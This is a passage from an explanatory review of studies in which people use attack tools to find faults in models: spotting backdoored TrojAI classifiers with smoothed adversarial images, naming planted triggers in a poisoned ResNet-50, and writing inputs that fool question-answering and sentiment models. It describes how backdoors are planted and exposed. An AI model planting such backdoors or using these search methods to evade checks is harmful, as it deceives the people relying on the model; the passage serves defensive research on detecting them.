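The paper describes the quiz questions by category but does not print them. The researchers said they wanted to find out whether AdvEx helps people understand "the concepts and impacts of adversarial attacks", and they told participants to learn as much as they could about the fast gradient sign method. The scores are therefore evidence on the first of the three questions set out earlier, whether people understand attacks in general. The study reports no scores for identifying the features a model depends on, picking the more reliable of two models or predicting which images an attack would flip.

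Researchers could test the last two with few changes to AdvEx, because it already computes the correct answers. They could let people explore two models on one set of images, then hide the accuracy bars and ask which model would lose more accuracy on a new set at ε = 0.03. They could also show a clean image that a model classifies correctly and ask whether a given attack would change the label. In this kind of task, called forward simulation, people predict what a model will output for a given input. A control group would see only the text and the models' accuracy on clean images. Feature dependence would be harder to test, since AdvEx does not calculate it.

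*AdvEx*, a master's thesis completed in June (You, 2023), concluded that the system was effective for teaching and for inspecting models, and that it could benefit experienced practitioners as well as learners. The paper that followed in November makes a narrower claim, presenting the system as a tool for novices, and the quiz supports this claim better.

No controlled study of AdvEx appears to have followed by late 2026, but work on teaching people about adversarial attacks has continued. *Panda or Gibbon?* (You and Zhao, 2024) is a beginner's introduction to the attacks, and *Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover) presents interactive activities that teach high-school students about adversarial examples. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents a classroom game in which pupils aged 10 to 15 try to trick an image classifier by changing their appearance or surroundings.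 A teacher could use the game to test what pupils know about that particular classifier by having them write down their prediction of its answer before each attempt.

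## A controlled experiment: spotting backdoored models with an interactive attack tool

The AdvEx quiz tested what learners knew about attacks in general, and it had no comparison group. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked people about particular models and compared different displays. Fifteen people with a background in computer science were split into three groups of five, and each person judged whether 50 image classifiers contained a backdoor. The group that used an attack tool with specially processed images was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the group that used the tool with ordinary adversarial images. The third group saw saliency maps and was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

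### Why attacking a backdoored model can expose its trigger

A backdoored classifier has learned a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's chosen label, called the target class. An adversarial attack searches for the easiest way to change the model's answer, so on a backdoored model it tends to find the same shortcut, even if the person running the attack has never seen the trigger.

Later work supports this. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that adversarial examples made for a backdoored model produced internal activity similar to that produced by images containing the trigger, and quite unlike that produced by adversarial examples made for a clean model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks on clean images disproportionately push a backdoored model towards its target class.

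Activity inside a network can be similar even when a person can't see the trigger in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbation of 3s and 7s exploited exactly what their classifier used, but it looked meaningless to people.

### How smoothing makes the trigger easier to see

Sun and colleagues dealt with this problem by attacking a smoothed version of each classifier. Smoothing replaces the classifier's scores for an image, f(x), with

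g(x) = average of f(x + z) over many random draws of z

where z is random noise added to every pixel, with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network's output can depend on fine patterns that matter only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. Noise drowns these patterns out, so they have little effect on the average. Broad shapes and blocks of strong colour survive the noise, and an attack on g has to work mainly by changing those.

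A simplified calculation shows how averaging over noisy copies of the image affects the gradient that the attack follows. Suppose that at one pixel, each copy's gradient has a part of size 1 that all copies share, plus an independent random part of typical size 5. In a single copy, the random part hides the shared part. Averaging over 100 copies leaves the shared part at 1 but shrinks the random part to about 5/√100 = 0.5.

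Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, made large adversarial changes to photographs, each aimed at a chosen class. The result looked like a grainy copy of the original when the network was ordinary, but like the chosen class when the network was smoothed. The pictures were more coherent with more smoothing noise. At high σ the attack tended to produce a single object, while at low σ it scattered pieces of the object around the image.

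Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a general explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They argue that robust models, including smoothed ones, respond more to changes in the parts of an image that carry information about its class than to arbitrary changes. For very small amounts of noise, they prove that a model resists unrealistic changes in this way exactly when its gradients point along realistic ones. Their argument concerns models without backdoors, but it suggests that an attack on a smoothed backdoored model should add something like the trigger to the image, at least when the training data is poisoned in the simplest way. Every training image with the trigger then has the target label, so the trigger itself carries information about the class.

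A backdoored classifier has usually not learned to handle heavy noise, so Sun and colleagues put a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from images, in front of it. This method, called denoised smoothing, leaves the classifier unchanged and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter presented a shorter version at a workshop in 2021, where they illustrated the method with classifiers that tell pandas from aeroplanes. One classifier's trigger was a small square of random colours, and another's was a small picture of Hello Kitty. When they attacked panda photographs using the smoothed classifiers, dense patches of colour appeared that were much less common with a clean classifier. They made the perturbations large enough to see so that signs of a backdoor would be conspicuous.

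They then cut out one of these coloured regions, or made a new patch from its colours, and pasted it onto other images. Against a backdoored classifier with more than two classes, the original trigger had an attack success rate of 72.6%, and the best new patch reached 89.2%. Two patches made the same way from a clean classifier's adversarial images caused that classifier to misclassify only 8.04% and 1.84% of images. A person can therefore look for a backdoor by making patches and checking whether any work.

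### What the participants did

The classifiers in the user study came from a dataset for TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. The dataset contains 200 classifiers, half of them backdoored, according to NIST's description, *Round 0 (Dry Run)*. Each classifier sorts invented traffic signs, superimposed on photographs of roads, into five classes. The dataset records which models are backdoored, so Sun and colleagues could score each judgement.

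Participants first saw 10 classifiers labelled as poisoned or clean, then marked the 50 test classifiers. Two of the groups used an interactive tool that displayed adversarial images and let people make patches from them, apply the patches to other images, and see how the classifier's predictions changed. Their decision rule was, in effect, to mark a classifier as poisoned if such a patch reliably fooled it. One of these groups saw adversarial images for the smoothed classifiers, and the other saw them for the original classifiers. The saliency group saw maps made from clean images and could not test patches.

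| Display or patch | Correct judgements | Patch success on backdoored models | Patch success on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed adversarial images | 89% | 97% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial images | 68% | 80% | 5% |
| Saliency maps | 52% | – | – |
| Random patches | – | 8% | 3% |

Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 models were backdoored. If they drew the 50 at random from the full set, between about 19 and 31 would be backdoored in 95% of draws. Someone who answered "poisoned" every time would then have scored between 38% and 62%, so the saliency group's 52% is not evidence that its members could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

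The patch results are valuable because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. A patch that changes a model's output on image after image is something the model responds to, unlike the monkey's face that the AEVis expert thought he had found. The random patches show that not just any coloured square would change these backdoored models' output.

Sun and colleagues stress that several of their own working patches looked entirely different from the planted trigger. They infer that a model trained on poisoned data can learn something different from the trigger the attacker intended. A participant could therefore correctly mark a model as backdoored, and demonstrate the fault, without knowing what the attacker planted.

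The ordinary-image group judged models correctly only 68% of the time, which is lower than its patches' success rates would suggest. The patches worked 80% of the time on backdoored models and 5% of the time on clean ones. If these rates were averages over all the models, and half the models were backdoored, then at least 60% of the backdoored models and at most 10% of the clean ones would have had a patch that worked on more than half of the images. Participants who marked a model as poisoned whenever its patch passed that threshold would have been right at least 75% of the time. Either participants did not apply this rule consistently, or the success rates cover only some of the models, perhaps those for which people found a promising patch.

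### Which comparisons are fair

The two groups with adversarial images could test patches in the same way and had the same rule. Only the images differed, so the difference between 89% and 68% is evidence that smoothing made the images more useful. Because both groups saw attacks, the comparison does not show how much either kind of image helped compared with seeing no attack at all.

The saliency group does not fill this gap, because it differed from the other two groups in more than the pictures its members saw. They also could not test a suspected trigger and had no rule based on such a test. Any of these differences could have lowered their score. Someone who can try out patches and watch the model's answers change has a powerful way to find a backdoor, whatever picture is on the screen.

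The maps had little chance of helping because each one explained the prediction for a clean image, which does not contain the trigger. For such an image, the backdoored model probably relies on the traffic sign, as a clean model would, so even a perfect map would show nothing suspicious. If the image had contained the trigger, the map might have highlighted it.

The 52% is very weak evidence of how well people use saliency maps when the maps contain relevant information. Sun and colleagues could reply that the comparison is realistic, because someone who downloads a suspect model has clean images but no examples of the trigger, and an attack can generate suspicious patterns from clean images while a saliency map cannot. This is a real advantage of attacks, but it follows from what the two methods do, so an experimenter hardly needs participants to establish it.

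A fourth group, given the patch tester and the rule but only clean images, could have separated these effects. Its members could have made patches by trial and error, and the difference between their score and the 68% would have measured how much ordinary adversarial images add. A fifth group, given saliency maps and the patch tester, would have made the comparison with saliency maps fair.

### How much fifteen people can show

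Each group's 250 judgements came from only five people. Some people may be more careful than others, and someone who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake 50 times. Judgements by the same person therefore tend to be right or wrong together, so 50 of them contain less information than 50 judgements by different people.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

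design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group's 250 judgements are equivalent to about 42 independent ones (250/5.9).

If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the 21-point gap between the two attack groups would be

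√(0.89 × 0.11/250 + 0.68 × 0.32/250) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. Clustering multiplies this by √5.9, which gives 8.6 points. The confidence interval must also be somewhat wider than usual because ten people provide only a rough estimate of how much individuals differ. The last column of this table includes both adjustments, using a t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom.

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval if judgements are independent | 95% interval if ρ = 0.1 |
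|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed against ordinary adversarial images | 21 | 14 to 28 | 1 to 41 |
| Smoothed adversarial images against saliency maps | 37 | 30 to 44 | 16 to 58 |
| Ordinary adversarial images against saliency maps | 16 | 8 to 24 | −8 to 40 |

After the adjustment, the evidence for a gap between smoothed and ordinary images drops from overwhelming to borderline. Smoothing still more likely than not helped, but the benefit could be anything from negligible to enormous. The largest gap remains clear, but several things changed at once in that comparison.

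The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. It would mean that people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points in the group with smoothed images and 15 points in the group with ordinary ones, which seems plausible for a new and fairly technical task. If the correlation were 0.02, the interval for the gap between these groups would run from about 9 to 33 points. If it were above about 0.11, the interval would include zero.

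An analysis of the ten individual scores would not require a guess about ρ. There are 252 ways to split ten people into two groups of five, so if everyone with smoothed images had outscored everyone with ordinary ones, the probability of this by chance under random assignment would be 1 in 252. Even five people per group can provide strong evidence when their scores do not overlap. The calculation would still not show how much the result depends on these particular 50 classifiers, some of which were presumably easier than others.

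### Simple models and visible triggers

The dataset was the simplest in the TrojAI series. NIST released it as a dry run, without the guarantee it planned for later rounds that the models were more than 99% accurate. NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset*, a catalogue entry updated in 2022, after the study, describes the dataset as a test of the programme's infrastructure and says it "should not be used for research". Poorly trained models could have made some of the official answers misleading, for instance if a model labelled as poisoned barely responded to its trigger. That would probably have lowered the scores of all three groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the differences between them.

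The kind of backdoor matters more, because all the triggers in the study were patches, which suit a tool for cutting out coloured regions and pasting them elsewhere. XAITK's *Explainable poisoned classifier identification*, the public page for the tool, says that the approach mostly covers patch triggers. Participants had also just seen 10 labelled models from the same programme, so they knew roughly what to look for. Someone checking a model for an unfamiliar type of trigger would not have such examples.

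The workshop paper includes a harder case, which Sun and colleagues analysed themselves. They gave a panda classifier a black-and-white trigger, whose colours are common in panda photographs. The smoothed adversarial images showed no obvious block of colour, only a tendency for black regions to have straight edges. By increasing the perturbation size, they could still cut out patches with success rates of 88.6% and 83.0%, higher than the original trigger's 75.8%. But they knew the model was backdoored, and a participant who didn't know might have stopped looking.

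The decision rule also assumes that no patch will reliably fool a clean model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that clean models develop when they learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a weakness much like a planted trigger. A participant who found one and marked the model as poisoned would be scored as wrong, despite having good reason to distrust the model.

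Sun and colleagues built the tool, chose the displays to compare it with and wrote the instructions. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a replication by another group would be very useful, and no group appears to have done one by late 2026. The closest later studies, including *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), use surveys with still images.

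### People or software?

Since 2020, most work on finding backdoors has aimed to automate the search. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, in which software works backwards from a model to a pattern that sets off its backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. Trigger inversion automates much of what the participants did by hand.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person involved. Training and running a classifier is expensive, so a manual inspection adds little to the total cost. An attacker who knows how an automatic detector works could also design a trigger to evade it. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker can try to evade people too, and the black-and-white trigger suggests one way to do so.

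The user study did not compare participants with an automated method. A script could have cut the most strongly coloured region out of each smoothed adversarial image, tested it on other images and applied the same decision rule. A simpler program could have counted how often attacks ended in each of the five classes, since a backdoored model's attacks tend to end in its target class. If either had reached 89%, the smoothed images would still have been useful, but having a person inspect them would have added nothing.

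Some newer triggers are very hard to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people looked at sets of five training images and tried to pick out the one that an attacker had altered. They did no better than chance, although the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like. The participants were judging images rather than models, and they had no attack tool. It is still unclear whether smoothing would make such a trigger visible, and whether a person would then recognise it.

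## Large surveys: naming a model's hidden trigger from attack images

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter asked fifteen people whether a model had a backdoor. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 people to identify the trigger itself. Participants saw images generated from a backdoored classifier and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would average 12.5%. They were right 47% of the time with the best single method and 49% with images from all nine methods together. The three best methods all came from work on adversarial attacks.

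### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper and colleagues started with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained it further on altered data to plant 12 triggers of three types.

Four triggers were patches. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the network label a picture "bullfrog" wherever in the picture it appeared. Another four were styles, applied by software that repainted the whole photograph in a different texture. The network labeled a photograph repainted in the style of jaguar fur a "vizsla", a breed of dog. The other four were natural objects, which the researchers planted by changing only the labels of ordinary photographs. For example, they relabeled pictures containing a fork as "cicada". Each patch or style required altering one training image in 3,000, and each object about one in 1,500. The network's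 accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The patches had attack success rates of 92% to 98%, and the styles 82% to 100%. The natural objects were much weaker, at 31% to 43%.

### How the methods make their images

The basic attack method makes an adversarial patch, a small square that pushes the classifier towards a chosen class when pasted into a photograph. The software looks for the patch p that minimises

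average over x, t and l of L(C(x with p pasted in), y) + λR(p)

Here C is the classifier, y is the target class and L is the loss, which is small when the classifier outputs y. The average covers many photographs x, random transformations t of the image and random positions l, so the patch's effect cannot depend on one background. R(p) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The software adjusts the pixels directly, and the result often looks like coloured texture.

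Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, kept this kind of objective but changed what the software could adjust. Their patch comes from an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and the attack alters only the numbers inside the generator. The attack can therefore combine shapes and objects that the generator can draw, but it can't easily add fine noise.

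In one example, the researchers wanted a classifier to mistake a bee for a fly. The pixel-level patch had no recognisable content, while the feature-level patch showed coloured circles. They guessed that the circles mattered and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into the picture of the bee. The classifier's answer changed from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence. This step tests the explanation because it uses a new image that the attack did not produce.

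The 2023 study included this method and two new variants. One retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches for the same target. The other, called SNAFUE, looks for real photographs that work like an attack. It first makes ten feature-level patches and records the classifier's internal response to each. Then it searches a pool of about 265,000 natural images for the 300 with the most similar responses, leaving out any the classifier already associates with the target class. It tests these 300 as patches and keeps the ten that raise the target class's score most.

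SNAFUE can only find what is in its pool, and it may miss some of that. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the pool, SNAFUE returned the true trigger among its ten images in only two cases.

Neuron visualisation, the kind of feature synthesis that Massif uses to depict neurons, generates an image without pasting anything into a photograph. The researchers applied it to the output neuron for the target class and to the ten neurons in the previous layer that most increased that output when doubled. They constructed the images in two ways. The Fourier version adds together waves of different frequencies, and the CPPN version uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour.

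The ninth method, TABOR, is a form of trigger inversion. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels, and it had worked poorly on larger ones.

### What people recognised

The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each method and one with all the images combined, each with a separate group of 100 paid contractors. Each question showed ten images from the method and asked what they resembled. The options were pictures if the trigger was a patch or style and words if it was a natural object, and the wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. The researchers added a question with an obvious answer to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

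The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages for each type of trigger come from the paper's results for the individual triggers.

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
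| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel-level adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level patch | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level patch, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods combined | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The combined survey produced the 49% that later became the record to beat, although the organisers of the follow-up competition attributed it to the best method. No single method scored above 47%. Casper and colleagues note that the combined survey's lead was not statistically significant.

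The comparison between pixel-level and feature-level patches matters most for attack visualisations, because both come from the same kind of attack. Feature-level patches, which are made with a generator, raised the score from 30% to 47%. The whole gain came from triggers that were natural objects, and the two methods scored about the same on patch triggers. A generator trained on photographs is probably better suited to drawing a sandwich than a green star.

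The study reports that images of inner neurons helped less than images of the output neuron. Only the CPPN images support this, with scores of 24% for inner neurons and 37% for the output neuron. The Fourier images did no better than guessing for either kind. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that images of single neurons add distractions. If so, this is a problem for tools such as Massif and Bluff, in which users interpret an attack neuron by neuron.

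The averages hide large differences between triggers:

| Trigger | Attack success rate (%) | Best single method (% correct) | All images combined (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | 95.8 | 97, output neuron, CPPN | 70 |
| Clownfish (patch) | 93.3 | 93, feature-level patch | 73 |
| Green star (patch) | 98.0 | 73, output neuron, CPPN | 55 |
| Strawberry (patch) | 92.0 | 69, retrained generator | 35 |
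| Jaguar (style) | 98.1 | 35, output neuron, Fourier | 12 |
| Elephant skin (style) | 100 | 43, retrained generator | 4 |
| Jellybeans (style) | 96.0 | 45, TABOR | 7 |
| Wood grain (style) | 82.0 | 26, feature-level patch | 7 |
| Fork (object) | 30.8 | 98, feature-level patch | 88 |
| Apple (object) | 38.7 | 97, SNAFUE | 94 |
| Sandwich (object) | 37.2 | 100, retrained generator | 96 |
| Donut (object) | 42.8 | 86, retrained generator | 45 |

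For every patch and natural object, more than two thirds of people identified the trigger from at least one method's images. If participants had seen only the best method's images for each trigger, they would have averaged 72% correct. The group that saw every method's images averaged 49%, presumably because the useful images were mixed with many misleading ones. People looking for an unknown trigger can't tell beforehand which method to trust.

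Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods without participants, using software to compare each saliency map with the known position of a patch trigger in the image. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

### Images that led people to the wrong answer

People guessing at random would pick the right option about 12 or 13% of the time. Of the 108 results for single methods, 26 were 5% or lower, whereas random guessing would produce about one that low. None of the people who saw output-neuron images (CPPN) for elephant skin or wood grain chose the right answer. The images must have steered them towards particular wrong options.

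The same effect can also help a method. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of the people who saw them picked jellybeans for the jellybean style. In their appendix, Casper and colleagues warn that people forced to choose may pick whichever option the noise most resembles, which makes a failed method look successful. The 12.5% is only the average that random guessing would give, not a measured control. A group that answered without seeing any images would have shown how far the options alone favoured the right answer. A group that saw images from a clean network would have been even more informative, because it would have shown which answers people choose when there is no trigger to find.

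No method reliably revealed the styles. Averaged over the nine methods, people were right 14% of the time. Luck probably inflates the best results in the table, because each is the highest of nine attempts. One likely reason for the failure is that a style covers the whole photograph, while most of the methods are designed to find a small square to paste into it. Weak triggers can't be the reason, because the styles had far higher attack success rates than the natural objects.

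### Could software take the survey instead?

The researchers also gave the questions to CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text or another image. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. People were clearly better overall, although confidence isn't quite the same measure as the percentage of people who chose correctly. Casper and colleagues concluded that studies with people were the best standard until automated methods improved. CLIP is now old, so this result is weak evidence of what software could do in 2026.

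### The 2024 competition

Casper and his colleagues then invited other researchers to do better in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' web page, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers showed them to 100 contractors. The prize for beating 49% was $4,000.

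Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team from UNIST, a South Korean university, set a new record with an entry that improved on the retrained generator. The runner-up, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 45%, so only the winners beat the old score. All the entrants still struggled to identify the style triggers. An entry with perfect answers on the other eight triggers and 12.5% on the styles would average 71%, so the new record probably lies between 49% and about 71%.

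Reese and colleagues give the runner-up's results for each trigger in the 2026 final report on the TrojAI programme. These results come from the competition's survey of 100 people, so they are not a separate replication. The entry, FEUD, makes an adversarial patch, has software describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it to fit the description. People recognised the clownfish 92% of the time and the sandwich 88%, but the apple only 3%. Average recognition was 59% for patches, 63% for natural objects and 12.5% for styles.

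FEUD's written descriptions, which Moore and Shriver published with their code, suggest what went wrong. For the jaguar style trigger, FEUD described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The trigger's target class was a breed of dog, so FEUD had apparently recovered ordinary features of that class, which it was designed to avoid. The Prototype Generation team, another entrant, similarly reported that features the network had learned in normal training tended to obscure the trigger.

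In the survey part of the competition, entrants could adjust a method until its images looked right, because the organisers had already published the 12 triggers. Entrants had to submit working code, but that doesn't show that a method tuned on these triggers would do as well on others.

### Four secret triggers

A second challenge avoided this problem. The network also contained four natural-object triggers that the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to identify them and had one guess for each. These guesses were the entrants' own and are separate from the survey results.

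| Entry | Spoon (→ lawn mower) | Carrot (→ drum) | Chair (→ coho salmon) | Potted plant (→ punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, improved generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
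| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

This is strong evidence that specialists can find unknown triggers of this type. The attack success rates were only 18% to 40%, and the competitors had no list of options, so they are very unlikely to have succeeded by chance. Several wrong guesses were again objects that resemble the target class or appear with it, such as a barrel for a drum and boxing gloves for a punching bag.

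Both entries that found all four triggers compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs, which doesn't make images, measures how strongly a network's score for a class responds to a concept expressed in words. It then ranks the concepts by how much more the backdoored network responds than an ordinary ImageNet network does. The UNIST team used differences between the two networks' predictions to help select its patches. Comparing the networks is sensible when a clean counterpart exists, as it does for ImageNet classifiers, but an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model may not have one.

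A method's success with specialists did not match its success with the public. TextCAVs came third in the survey, although its developer named every secret trigger. In the 2023 survey, people who saw SNAFUE's images picked the right natural object 77% of the time, but the competitor who used SNAFUE named only one of the four secret triggers. That result is weak evidence because it comes from one person and four triggers. Still, picking an object such as a carrot from eight options is easier than naming it without a list.

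*TextCAVs* (2024) presents its result as a sign of the method's potential for interactive debugging, in which a user thinks of a concept, tests it and then thinks of another. But the method's developer is not a typical user, and the challenge did not compare his performance with and without the tool.

### What the survey leaves out

Unlike the competitors, the survey's participants saw only fixed images and couldn't test their ideas on the network. The interactive study by Sun and colleagues was informative because its participants could run such tests. With that ability, someone in the survey who suspected that the trigger was a fork could have run a few photographs of forks through the network and counted how many it labeled as cicadas. The survey's scores may therefore underestimate what people could find with a working tool.

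In other ways the task was much easier than a real investigation. The researchers told each method the target class and, where a trigger worked only on one class of picture, that class too. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have to generate images for all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images at ten per class, and then decide which looked odd. The survey's participants also knew that the right answer was among the eight options.

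Participants answered a question about what the pictures resembled, which they could do without knowing that a classifier existed. The survey measures whether a method turns something the model depends on into a picture that ordinary people can recognise. A useful display needs recognisable pictures, but participants did not judge whether the network was reliable or work out for themselves that it had learned a false association.

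The number of triggers limits the conclusions more than the number of people does. With 100 people per group, the standard error of each percentage is at most 5 points, as Casper and colleagues note. That accounts for variation in how people answer the same questions, but not for how the methods would do on other triggers. Feature-level patches beat pixel-level ones by 17 points on average, but did worse on four of the 12 triggers. If the 12 were a random sample of possible triggers, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −9 to 43 points. All 12 triggers were in the same network, so the survey cannot show how much the methods' ranking depends on it.

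Casper and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The results may be sensitive to the multiple-choice format and the small set of triggers, they write, and planted triggers may be much easier to find than natural faults because networks learn them unusually strongly. They therefore doubt that failure on the task is strong evidence against a method. They defend planted triggers because these provide a known answer and require people to identify features that an ordinary test set would not contain. The competition report calls such tests a "basic sanity check".

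The task is more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. A method that is given the target class and still can't produce a recognisable picture of a strongly learned patch is unlikely to expose a subtler fault. A high score is harder to interpret, because real faults do not come with a target class or a list of options. A low score on style triggers may not rule a method out, because the survey may be at fault. Casper and colleagues allow that these triggers may be too hard for untrained people to identify from pictures, and that a specialist might still have learned something from the same images. The winning team next addressed style triggers in a talk, *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024).

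## Experiments in which people use a tool to search for a model's failures

In some studies, unlike in Casper and colleagues' surveys, participants try to make a model fail by writing or choosing inputs and seeing how it responds. Most of these studies used language models. A tool can help participants by explaining the model's answers, returning those answers quickly or suggesting inputs to try. Most tools do at least two of these things, and few experiments have varied one while holding the others fixed.

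### Writing trivia questions that defeat a computer

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions that people could answer but a computer system could not. As a writer typed, the interface showed the system's top five guesses, marked where the system first got the answer right, and highlighted the words that mattered most to its guess. In the paper's example, a writer starts a question about Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system gets the answer almost at once. When the writer replaces Pohl's name with a description of his job, the system guesses Chopin instead.

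With no time limit, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, and they clearly found real weaknesses in the models. A sample of 60 was no harder for human players, who answered 89.7% correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary championship questions. But the first round of questions cut the accuracy of a neural network that none of the writers had targeted from 54.1% to 32.4%. A stronger system beat an expert team 475–200 on ordinary questions but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on these.

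Every author had the full interface, so the study can't show how much any part of it helped. In one example from the editing logs, an author removed a highlighted phrase containing "ellipse" and "parabola", and the system changed its answer from conic section to sphere. In another, an author kept editing the highlighted words, failed to fool the system and gave up. In interviews, several authors said the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which earlier questions had used many times. They could have spotted these clues without any highlighting, by seeing how early the system answered correctly.

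### What explanations add to live feedback

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowdworkers to guess whether a classifier had labelled a hotel review genuine or fake. The crowdworkers then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the label flipped, without changing the experience it described. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence change as they edited. The groups, of about 25 people each, differed only in the explanations they saw during 20 practice reviews. After every two practice reviews, everyone edited one test review without explanations, for a total of 10 test reviews.

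When the classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model, people who had seen no explanations flipped 12.4% of the test reviews. Groups that had seen influential words highlighted by two standard methods flipped 7.7% and 13.6%, neither clearly different from the control. The best group, which flipped 31.6%, had seen highlights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, along with a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each label. People who had seen the same highlights without the list flipped 21.3%, which was not significantly better than the control.

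The list described the classifier's behaviour across thousands of reviews, so people could apply it to a review they had never seen. Highlights on a single review may not carry over to other reviews. But even the successful group got no better at forward simulation. In every BERT group, people guessed the classifier's label correctly between 56% and 61% of the time. The successful group had learned some words that would push the output in a given direction, but not how the classifier would classify a whole review.

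### Live feedback and suggested inputs

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to different versions of a writing task. The workers read a short passage from Wikipedia and wrote five questions about it. A question counted as a success if a model answered it wrongly and other workers confirmed that the question and its intended answer were valid.

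| Help given to the writers | Success rate | Time per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 3.2 hours |
| Model's live answers, plus a bonus for fooling it | 1.86% | 1.4 hours |
| Suggested questions, chosen as the most typical | 0.62% | 2.4 hours |
| Suggested questions, chosen because the model answered them badly | 4.02% | 29 minutes |

Live answers came with a bonus, which may explain part of the threefold gain in the second row. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how the software chose its suggestions. Suggesting typical questions did not raise the success rate, while suggesting questions that the software had already tried on the model raised it more than sixfold. In that condition, the software did much of the searching and the worker's job was partly to correct or reject what it found, so a high success rate doesn't show that the workers learned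 anything about the model.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which runs this kind of search in a loop. A language model (GPT-3 in the paper's experiments) takes a few test sentences and generates many similar ones. The software runs these through the model under test and shows the user those that the model fails or comes closest to failing. The user keeps the valid ones, which become the starting point for the next round.

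Ten experts used AdaTest and an older method, CheckList, to test a commercial sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and the text generator GPT-2. They had eight minutes for each task and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave CheckList a matching interface with the same live scoring, so quick feedback cannot explain the difference. AdaTest's suggestions probably explain it, although CheckList also has its own way of generating examples.

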